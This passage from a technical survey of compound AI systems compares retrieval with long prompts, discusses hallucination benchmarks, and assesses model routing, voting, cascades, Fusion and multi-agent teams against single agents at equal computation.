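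Cost is another limit. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists the model's standard price as $4 per million input tokens, or $0.20 if the tokens are cached, which means Google has kept the processed text from an earlier request. Filling the prompt would cost $4 for the first question and $0.20 for each later one about the same documents. A retriever that selected 10,000 tokens would reduce the cost to $0.04 per question, even without caching. The difference would hardly matter for a few questions about one contract, but it would matter for a service that handles a million questions a day.

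Putting all the documents in the prompt, instead of only retrieved passages, could raise or lower accuracy. The crucial passage can't be left out, but the model has to find it among much more irrelevant text. OpenAI warned in its guidance for o1-preview, cited in *From Medprompt to o1*, that too much retrieved text could make answers worse. A developer would have to compare how often the retriever misses the evidence with how often the model overlooks it in the full text.

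The two methods also work together. A retriever that can pass on 200 passages instead of five is more likely to include the right one, so its ranking can be less precise.

### Guessing without search

A model that answers from memory can leave out a fact or get it wrong, and a wrong answer is usually worse because the user may believe it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes a test that measures both kinds of failure, with questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy or were public, so scores from before the change aren't directly comparable with later ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers each question once without tools.

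The "hallucination rate" in this test is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't fully correct:

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean half of a model's answers are wrong. The test also has an overall score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the published figures are enough to calculate how often three leading models were right and wrong in October 2026. The percentages are rounded.

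| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |

Claude answered the most questions correctly but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon. A user might prefer Claude if they can check every answer, and a model that declines more often if they can't.

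Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in November. The successor did better on Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability. A low rate also doesn't imply broad knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier set of questions, at 1%.

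The rate also counts guesses and false beliefs the same way. A model counts as hallucinating whether it learned a wrong date from its training data or made one up.

Because the models have no tools, the test doesn't measure how often they would be wrong with search, or whether they would misreport a document in the prompt. It also leaves out the decision of when to search, which matters in many compound systems. A tendency to guess from memory may do little harm if the scaffold searches for every question, but a model that controls when to search may answer from memory when it should have looked the fact up.

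## Do mixed models beat the best single one?

Most of the systems described so far call one model many times. A system can also combine models from different developers, in the hope that one gets right what another gets wrong. It can route each question to one model, take a vote among the models' answers, or synthesize a new answer from them. It can also use a cascade, which asks a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one only if the first answer looks doubtful.

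### The co-failure ceiling

Routers, cascades and votes can only return an answer that some model in the pool gave, so they fail when every model is wrong. The share of questions that every model gets wrong is the co-failure rate, β, and the system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β.

If three models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, all three fail on 0.2³ = 0.8% of questions, and a perfect router would score 99.2%. If they all fail on the same questions, that share (β) rises to 20%, and no router or vote can beat a single model.

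Voting often scores below a perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever at least one model has it. If three models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Voting can even be less accurate than each model alone. Suppose each pair of models gives the same wrong answer on a different tenth of the questions, while the third model is right. Each model is still 80% accurate, and a perfect router would score 100% because at least one model is right on every question. But the shared wrong answer wins the vote on 30% of the questions, so voting scores 70%.

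Developers often judge whether models complement each other by how correlated each pair's errors are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) shows that these pairwise correlations can't determine β for three or more models. In the example below, each model is wrong on 20% of questions, and both models in any pair are wrong together on 4%. Independent errors would give the same 4%, so the pairwise correlation is zero in every row.

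| All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Exactly one wrong | None wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 36% | 52% | 100% |
| 0.8% | 9.6% | 38.4% | 51.2% | 99.2% |
| 4% | 0% | 48% | 48% | 96% |

Each added model helps less as the pool grows. Suppose that a share π of questions is too hard for every model, and that on the rest each of m models errs independently with probability α. Then the share of questions that all m models get wrong is β = π + (1 − π)αᵐ. With π = 5% and α = 20%, β is 5.8% for three models and 5.0% for ten, and adding more can't reduce it below 5%.

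### What 67 models get wrong together

Chen measured β on a pool of up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The ceiling is also the score of a perfect router.

| Test | Questions | All models wrong | 95% interval for β | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
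| Programming contests | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA, free response | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% | 77% | 87.3% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | under 3% | 84.6% | 100% |

A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on the same 2.1% of the mathematics problems. The actual share was about two and a half times as high.

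In the two GPQA rows, the share of questions that every model got wrong rose from about zero to 12.7% when Chen removed the answer options from 79 questions. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If 52 models each guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is less than one in a million. A perfect router's score would include those lucky guesses, but no real router could identify which model had guessed right, so the 100% ceiling on the multiple-choice version is misleading.

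The rates are uncertain because each test had only 5 to 17 shared failures. The code result covers only 18 models, and five language models graded the free-response answers. The mathematics scores look oddly low. Reasoning models had passed 90% on MATH-500 by the end of 2024, yet the best of these 67 models scored 83.6%. Chen matched final answers automatically, so if the grader misread a correct answer or the answer key was wrong, that problem could count as a failure by every model.

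Even so, the ceilings leave room to improve by about 10 points in mathematics, code and free-response science. The harder problem is picking the right model for each question. Chen tested this with 15 models on an easier mix of questions, where the best model scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. The best of four routers, a simple text classifier, captured only 9% of that gap, which is within the margin of error. Two stronger classifiers did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, picked the same model for every question. When the best models disagreed, the wording of a question apparently gave little indication of which one would be right.

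Across all 455 possible trios of the 15 models, a simple majority vote scored on average 2 points below the trio's best member on the easier mix and 10 points below it on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam, because weak models outvoted strong ones. Mixing models helped only when Chen restricted the pool to six models of similar accuracy. Three different models then beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro, but the gain on MATH-500 was not statistically significant.

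Chen concludes that combining models on tasks with checkable answers rarely beats using the best single model unless there is a strong signal about which model suits each question. The evidence is strongest for the 15-model pool. Chen trained no routers on the 67-model results, because the logs didn't include the questions.

### Saving money with a cascade

A combination of models can be useful without being more accurate if it costs less. The best-known early example is FrugalGPT, a 2023 system that the Berkeley post reported cut costs by up to 90%.

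Suppose a cheap model is right with probability a and a strong one with probability A. Sending a random share e of questions to the strong model gives an accuracy of a + e(A − a). A perfect cascade would send the same share but choose only questions the cheap model got wrong. It would never discard a right answer, so its accuracy would be a + eA. To match the accuracy of random routing, it would therefore need only (A − a)/A as many calls to the strong model. In Chen's test, GPT-5-nano scored 74.8% using five samples and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.1%, so the perfect cascade would need 19% as many calls. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the strong model does as well on the questions the cheap model got wrong as on the others.

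A real cascade has to estimate when the cheap model is wrong. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026), a post from an open-source router project, lists several possible signals, including the model's token probabilities and a second call that checks the answer. Chen used agreement among the five GPT-5-nano samples, and the resulting cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than random mixing at the same cost. The advantage almost disappeared when Chen added enough noise to make the signal barely better than chance.

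*SCOPE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to systems whose steps differ in difficulty. It chooses a model for each step to minimize cost while keeping quality above a set threshold. Testing every combination on a full set of examples would cost too much, so SCOPE tests a combination on one example at a time and drops it once it is clearly too poor or too expensive. On new data-processing tasks, the combinations it chose cost 2–5% as much as a high-quality reference system, with competitive quality.

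*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) reports a similar saving on a banking benchmark. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model and, in one configuration, sent difficult cases to a larger model. The reported saving does not account for developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

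The co-failure ceiling doesn't apply to synthesis. If one report has the right date and the wrong name, and another has the reverse, a model that reads both can write a correct report. It can also introduce errors into a correct answer, so synthesis has no guaranteed minimum either.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for synthesizing answers from different models. In the main version of the method, six open models answer a question independently. Each then sees all six answers and writes a new one, and a final model combines the new answers into the reply.

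Mixture-of-Agents scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. The benchmark has 805 everyday instructions, and a GPT-4-based judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for the judge's tendency to prefer long replies. Mixture-of-Agents made 13 model calls per question and GPT-4o made one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mixture or the extra computation was responsible for the higher score.

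In a second experiment, a final model combined six answers from a single round. The system scored 61.3% when the answers came from six different models and 56.7% when one model produced all six. Combining the answers also clearly beat having the final model pick one of them. Wang and colleagues concluded that diversity helped.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same benchmark. They sampled six answers from the best of the six models, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and used the same final model as before to combine them. This method, which they called Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, against 59.1% for the mixture.

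The disagreement seems to come from the choice of single model. The 2024 comparison apparently used Qwen1.5-110B, since that model's score as the only source of answers is the same 56.7%. Wang and colleagues also reported 63.8% with WizardLM as the only source, which is higher than the mixture's 61.3%.

Li and colleagues then varied the quality and diversity of the answers in about 70 combinations on each of three tests. Both helped, but quality mattered more. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 for diversity. Mixing in weaker models raises diversity but lowers quality, so it often does more harm than good.

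Mixing did win narrowly in one case. The researchers combined tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics, and used three small models that each specialised in one of them. The best mixture averaged 60.0%, against 59.7% for six samples from the best all-round model. When the system knew which test each question came from and sampled the matching specialist six times, the average rose to 62.7%, so good routing helped more than mixing.

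### OpenRouter's Fusion test

The dispute returned in 2026 with much stronger models. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, introduced a service called Fusion, in which several models research a question in parallel using web search. A judge model then lists where their reports agree, contradict each other or leave gaps, and a final model call uses that analysis to write the answer.

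*Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, a June 2026 company post by Thomas, reports results on 100 research tasks. The tasks come from a benchmark described in *DRACO* (2026), which adapted them from real requests to Perplexity's research service. A model grades each answer on about 39 criteria, such as whether it includes a particular fact or cites a primary source, and errors can lower the score. In each fused version below, Opus 4.8 also wrote the final answer.

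| Models doing the research | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone, no fusion | 58.8% | |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | +6.7 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% | +2.1 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | +0.7 |

Of the 9.5 points gained, 6.7 came without a second kind of model. Replacing the second Opus run with GPT-5.5 added 2.1 points, which is the best estimate of the effect of diversity because the number of research runs stayed the same. Adding Gemini gained another 0.7 points, but this could come from either the new model or the third run it added.

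It is less clear why fusing Opus with itself helped. The fused version researched the question twice, analysed both reports and wrote a third, while Opus alone did the research once. OpenRouter did not give any single model as much computation as the fused version used. Thomas suspects that Opus alone would have scored higher if the test had allowed it more tool calls. If so, one longer run might have achieved part of the gain.

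OpenRouter's results also warrant caution because the company sells the service it tested and published no margins of error. The grader was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the choice of grader can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of systems tends to stay the same. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 65.3% alone and 69.0% when fused with GPT-5.5, but its content filters blocked seven tasks, so both figures cover only the other 93. Opus fused with itself scored 65.5%, which is too close to Fable 5's score without fusion to tell which did better.

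The single-model scores also changed greatly between two versions of the test. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), published on 29 May, reported scores of 40.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 27.3% for Kimi K2.6. In June they scored 60.3% and 53.7%. Thomas doesn't explain the increases, which are far larger than any gain from diversity in the table. In the May test, adding Gemini to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed the overall score, from 66.0% to 65.9%, because better results on academic questions were offset by worse ones on general knowledge.

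A competitor has since repeated the basic result. *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion* reports 70.6% for a larger panel that included DeepSeek and Kimi, with Opus 4.8 again writing the final answer. This makes it more credible that fusion improves research reports, but the test used the same grader, and the larger panel used even more computation.

### Learned orchestrators

Mixture-of-Agents and Fusion follow a fixed procedure for every question. A learned orchestrator is a model trained to decide which models to use and how. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two that direct a pool of models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

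The simpler one, Fugu, is a router. To train it, Sakana ran every model in the pool several times on questions with known answers and taught Fugu to predict which models would do best. Sakana then used an evolutionary search to adjust Fugu on complete tasks from coding assistants, where a model that plans well may still be poor at editing files. Fugu can switch models at each turn. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a command shell, it alternated between GPT-5.5 and Opus, and called Opus at critical points in debugging.

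Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it specifies an instruction, the model that will carry it out, and the earlier results that model may see. Sakana trained it by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the plan led to a right answer, 0.5 if it led to a wrong one, and 0 if the software couldn't read the plan.

Sakana AI compared Fugu and Fugu-Ultra with three single models, including Opus and GPT-5.5, on 11 benchmarks. Fugu-Ultra beat the best of the three on seven, tied on one and lost on three. It scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Pro, against 69.2% for Opus, but lost to GPT-5.5 on a test of finding details in long texts, 93.6% to 94.8%. The simpler Fugu scored 59.0% on SWE-bench Pro, ten points below Opus, so it must often have picked the wrong model.

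The averages across all 11 benchmarks separate the benefit of routing from that of combining work:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, the best single model overall | 70.5% |
| Fugu | 71.9% |
| The best of the three models on each benchmark | 72.8% |
| Fugu-Ultra | 74.4% |

Fugu scored slightly higher than any single model, but a user who knew which model was best at each kind of task would have scored higher than Fugu. Fugu-Ultra scored 1.6 points more than that user would have, but it used up to five steps, while the user's model answered alone. Sakana used the scores reported by the single models' developers where it could, so differences in test set-up may account for some of these margins.

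Sakana also had Fugu-Ultra and three single models run 123 experiments each to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra had the lowest average error, but its lead over the best single model was smaller than the variation between its own runs. In September 2026, the company released a second version of Fugu-Ultra, along with Fugu Max, which Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) presents as a way to get good results at the lowest possible cost.

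### Will combinations always lead?

Andrew Trask, a former DeepMind researcher, drew a much broader conclusion from the Fusion results. In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, he argues that the most capable system will from now on always be a combination of models, because different models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. He also says a company that trains a stronger model can't regain the lead, because others will add that model to their combination.

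With a perfect router, mixed models would almost certainly beat the best single one. The router could never do worse than the best model in its pool, since it could send every question there, and it would do better whenever another model is right where the best one is wrong. But nobody has a perfect router, and the four that Chen tested produced no reliable gain. Voting did worse than the best model taking part.

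Trask also cites the long record of ensembles in machine learning, which he says won benchmarks so reliably that conferences banned them. Many of those ensembles averaged numerical predictions. If k equally good models have errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, averaging reduces the variance to σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), so it helps most when ρ is low. If some models are worse than others, a plain average can be less accurate than the best model alone. Weights can correct for this, as Trask notes. But written answers can't simply be averaged, so a system needs a vote or another model to combine them.

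His prediction that adding more models would keep raising the Fusion scores has mixed support. The competitor's larger panel scored higher, but a third model added nothing in May and only 0.7 points in June.

The conclusion that the leading companies have lost their advantage is even weaker. The best panels used those companies' models, and an Anthropic model wrote the final answers. A company can also withhold its best model from outside combinations. For example, Fugu's pool didn't include Fable 5 or Anthropic's Mythos Preview because neither was publicly available.

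Trask himself notes that Opus fused with itself matched Fable 5. A company can do that without using its competitors' models. Fable 5 fused with GPT-5.5 scored 69.0%, but OpenRouter didn't publish a score for Fable 5 fused with itself, so it's unclear whether that result required a second company's model.

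## Do several agents beat one at equal computation?

The panels in the last section combined models from different developers, and each model usually worked on the whole question. A multi-agent system, or team, more often divides the work among copies of one model or closely related models. Teams tend to use far more computation than a single agent, so a higher score alone doesn't show that dividing the work helped.

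### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the team behind Claude's Research feature, which handles questions that need a lot of searching:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan in a separate memory, because the software cuts off its context at 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates several subagents and gives each one part of the question.
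3. Each subagent searches in its own context and sends back a condensed version of what it found.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and creates more subagents if something is missing.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The team divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's figure that working in parallel cut research time on complex questions by up to 90%.

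Anthropic attributes its teams' advantage mainly to using more tokens. Its single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. However, upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

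A single agent can't necessarily use four times as many tokens, because they may not fit in one context. The 90.2% gain may therefore come from more computation, more context space, or both. Anthropic also warned that teams work poorly when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. It added that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

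### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that with equal computation, a single agent should do at least as well as a team. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that team members write after reading C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Because M comes from C alone, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives:

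I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A message can't hold more information about the answer than the context it came from. Suppose the answer is one of four equally likely cities, so identifying it takes two bits of information. A context that identifies the city supplies both bits. If the message includes only the country, and two of the four cities are there, it supplies one bit, and an agent that sees only the message has to guess between those two cities.

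The lowest error rate achievable with C is also no higher than the lowest achievable with M, because anyone who has C could first write M and then follow the same procedure a team uses to get from M to an answer.

This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook things in long contexts, so a real model can do better with a short, clear message than with the long text it was drawn from, without contradicting the theorem. The argument also assumes that C includes everything the team saw. Anthropic's subagents fetched new documents, so the argument covers that case only if the single agent reads all those documents too.

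### Equal budgets in practice

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several facts in sequence, taken from FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all without tools. Every system had the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens used for intermediate reasoning. The single agent could use the full amount in one call, while a team had to divide it.

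The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the four models and two question sets. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and workers solve them in order. The role team has two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. In debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble, a judge picks from several independent answers.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
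|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the best average at every cap above 100 tokens, but at 10,000 tokens three of the team designs were within a point of it. A fifth design, which solved subtasks in parallel, also scored below the single agent at every cap except the lowest.

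Teams beat the single agent with some models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate won on MuSiQue at every token cap, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. The ensemble led on FRAMES at the two highest caps, by 71.9% to 69.2% at 10,000 tokens. The largest gap was on FRAMES at 100 tokens, where the sequential team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%.

Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's budget controls can exaggerate such gains, because Google treats the requested budget as a guide, not a strict limit. With a requested budget of 100 tokens on FRAMES, the sequential team used 281 thinking tokens on average by Google's count, and the single agent used 84. With 5,000 tokens requested on MuSiQue, debate used 4,644 and the single agent used 1,526. The counts are also doubtful, because at high budgets Google reported several times as many tokens as the visible reasoning contained.

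The single agent closed most of its gap with debate on MuSiQue when given a longer prompt, with instructions to identify ambiguities in the question and compare interpretations before answering. At the 5,000-token cap, the longer prompt raised its score from 41.9% to 45.5%. Debate still scored 1.5 points higher, but the margins of error overlapped.

The experiment therefore matched the systems' token limits rather than the number of tokens they used. Many of the single agent's wins are more impressive because it used fewer tokens. With the DeepSeek model and a 1,000-token cap, it scored 40.7% on MuSiQue using 519 tokens, while debate scored 31.5% using 998. But if a model tends to stop thinking early, a team can be a practical way to make it use more of the tokens it is allowed.

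The two approaches also fail on different questions. In 1,175 MuSiQue cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right in 124 and only the sequential team was right in 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. Sometimes this turned up an answer that the single agent had missed, but it also led the team away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply. Choosing the right answer whenever either system gave it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent.

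To test the assumption about context use, Tran and Kiela damaged the text they gave to Qwen3-30B. With 30% of the tokens masked, the single agent scored 23.4% and the sequential team 22.1%. With 70% masked, the team led with 23.1% to the single agent's 22.0%. Replacing tokens with random ones reversed the ranking more clearly. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to an ordinary long document, never put the team ahead.

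### Which tasks suit a team?

These questions had no tools or changing environment. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a study from Google and MIT, looked at tasks in which agents act and respond to the results. It tested 260 configurations, covering nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks, and five ways of organising the work.

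One of the five designs was a single agent. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team had an orchestrator that assigned and checked work. A decentralized team discussed the task as equals, and a hybrid team combined an orchestrator with direct messages between workers. The table shows the relative change in average score for two of the multi-agent designs compared with the single agent.

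| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Change with a centralized team | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-shell tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
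| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Decentralized teams did best on research and office tasks, with gains of 9.2% and 5.6%. Using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all team designs and benchmarks.

The finance tasks can be divided among agents: one reads company filings while others look at news and business operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. PlanCraft tasks are mostly short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did any necessary work. The team's messages used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

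Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent scores above about 45%. The threshold comes from a regression in which two terms make the benefit of extra agents proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which is a score of roughly 45%.

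The evidence for the exact threshold is weak. The 0.040 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the term containing 0.236 is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for results from the same benchmark being similar. The single agent's score remains a significant predictor after that correction, but its own coefficient is positive, which mostly means that every kind of system does better on easier tasks.

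Some results also don't fit a simple cutoff. The single agent scored almost the same on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but a centralized team did much better than the single agent on Finance Agent and worse on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone on the finance tasks, just above the threshold, and still gained 70% from a centralized team. How well a task divides therefore seems to matter at least as much as how well one agent does on it.

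The full regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in scores it wasn't fitted to. A much simpler version, with only model ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360. The full version was more useful for ranking designs and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the two benchmarks that were most expensive to run, each configuration ran on only 20 tasks, so the margins of error are about 20 percentage points.

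Kim and colleagues also estimate that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central orchestrator. These figures are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Failure rates themselves rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. It makes sense that teams with an orchestrator amplified errors less, since an orchestrator can reject a faulty result before it reaches the final answer. But the amplification figure did not significantly predict performance once the regression included the other measures.

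### A million steps

The strongest case for dividing the work comes from very long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a system by Meyerson and colleagues that completed a million-step task without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

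If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing L steps without an error is pᴸ. Even at 99.99% per step, a million steps would almost certainly include an error. An even chance of completing them all requires an error rate of at most about 0.7 per million steps.

Meyerson and colleagues had several fresh agents vote on each step until one answer led by a set number of votes, k. If each vote is right with probability p, errors are independent, and only one wrong answer is possible, the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. At p = 99%, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million per step, which gives a 36% chance of completing a million steps without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%.

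Voting alone wouldn't have been enough, because the agents could also have lost information between steps. They could avoid this because a short message can list the position of every disk in the puzzle, but few tasks can be described so briefly and completely. The result shows that a system can keep going far beyond the point where a single growing context would have failed. It isn't a comparison at equal computation, though, because the system needed several calls for every step.

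### Long contexts or lossy handoffs

Anchan and Sen try to reconcile this success with Tran and Kiela's argument. In their model, a single agent makes more mistakes as its context grows, and a team loses information each time one agent hands work to the next. The better choice depends on which effect is larger.

Let ε be the probability that a step fails, and let g = −log(1 − ε). The chance that a whole task succeeds is then e^−G, where G is the sum of g over all the steps. Suppose g rises by λ for every token in the context and each step adds n tokens. After every step, a new agent takes over with a summary of s tokens, and the handoff adds a loss of h. Dividing the task in this way beats a single agent when the number of steps L satisfies:

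L > 2(h + λs) / (λn)

Their running example is an agent that keeps a ledger, a list of transactions with a running balance. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. They assume a handoff loss of 0.02 and set g at 0.002 plus 0.000005 for each token of context. The formula gives 21.5, so using a new agent for every transaction works better from the 22nd transaction on.

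However, using a new agent for every transaction requires too many handoffs. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λn)), or 4.5 in this example. The table gives the chance of an error-free ledger under these assumptions.

| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent for each transaction | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
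| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, λ is zero and a single agent does at least as well at any length. Tran and Kiela reached the same conclusion by assuming perfect context use.

Anchan and Sen then ran a real ledger test with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Some transactions cancelled or released an amount recorded three to twelve steps earlier and identified it only by reference number, so a handoff note that left out the amount would cause an error. They measured how the single agent's accuracy fell as its context grew and how much harm a handoff did. From these measurements alone, they predicted that a system with a new agent every five steps would start to beat the single agent at 10 transactions. It beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within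 nine percentage points of the prediction each time.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from one model and one artificial task, in which the researchers padded each transaction to about 400 tokens. They tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so the results don't show where the advantage begins.

The type of mistake matters too. In an earlier experiment, the same model solved arithmetic problems placed after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic accuracy stayed about the same, but the share of replies missing a required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. The instruction to include that line was at the top of the context, so repeating it next to the question might fix the problem with less computation than adding agents.

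In this model, the benefit comes from a fresh context rather than a second agent. A single agent that periodically replaced its history with a summary would get the same benefit, with the same drawback from the handoff.

Anchan and Sen also review results by Jwalapuram and colleagues that come close to an equal-cost comparison. The task was to track the transactions of several investors through long tables of prices. GPT-5 scored 57.0% when it answered repeatedly and took a vote among its answers. Experts designed a team for the task using the same model, with separate agents for each investor and ordinary code to coordinate them. This team scored 96.5% and cost 16% more. Six automated methods for building teams gained at most 6.6 points on this task, at roughly two to five times the cost of voting. On most other tests, voting beat these automated methods, often at less than a tenth of the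 cost.

The expert design barely helped a weak model, GPT-4o, which went from 22.1% to 22.6%. The gain was presumably small because GPT-4o made too many mistakes even in a short context.

How often teams are worthwhile depends on how many real tasks divide this cleanly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* also argues that gains are large only for tasks whose parts need little shared context. It calls the share of such tasks an open problem but says that most economically relevant tasks probably qualify.

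### Agents that serve customers

The 45% rule came from tasks without a user. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested it on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Another model played the customer and supplied information as the conversation went on. In the telecoms tasks, the customer also had to change settings on a phone.

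Yang and Shi compared a team of agents with a single agent in about 7,950 conversations, using six models. The team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi capped the team's output at four times the single agent's typical output, counting hidden reasoning and messages between agents.

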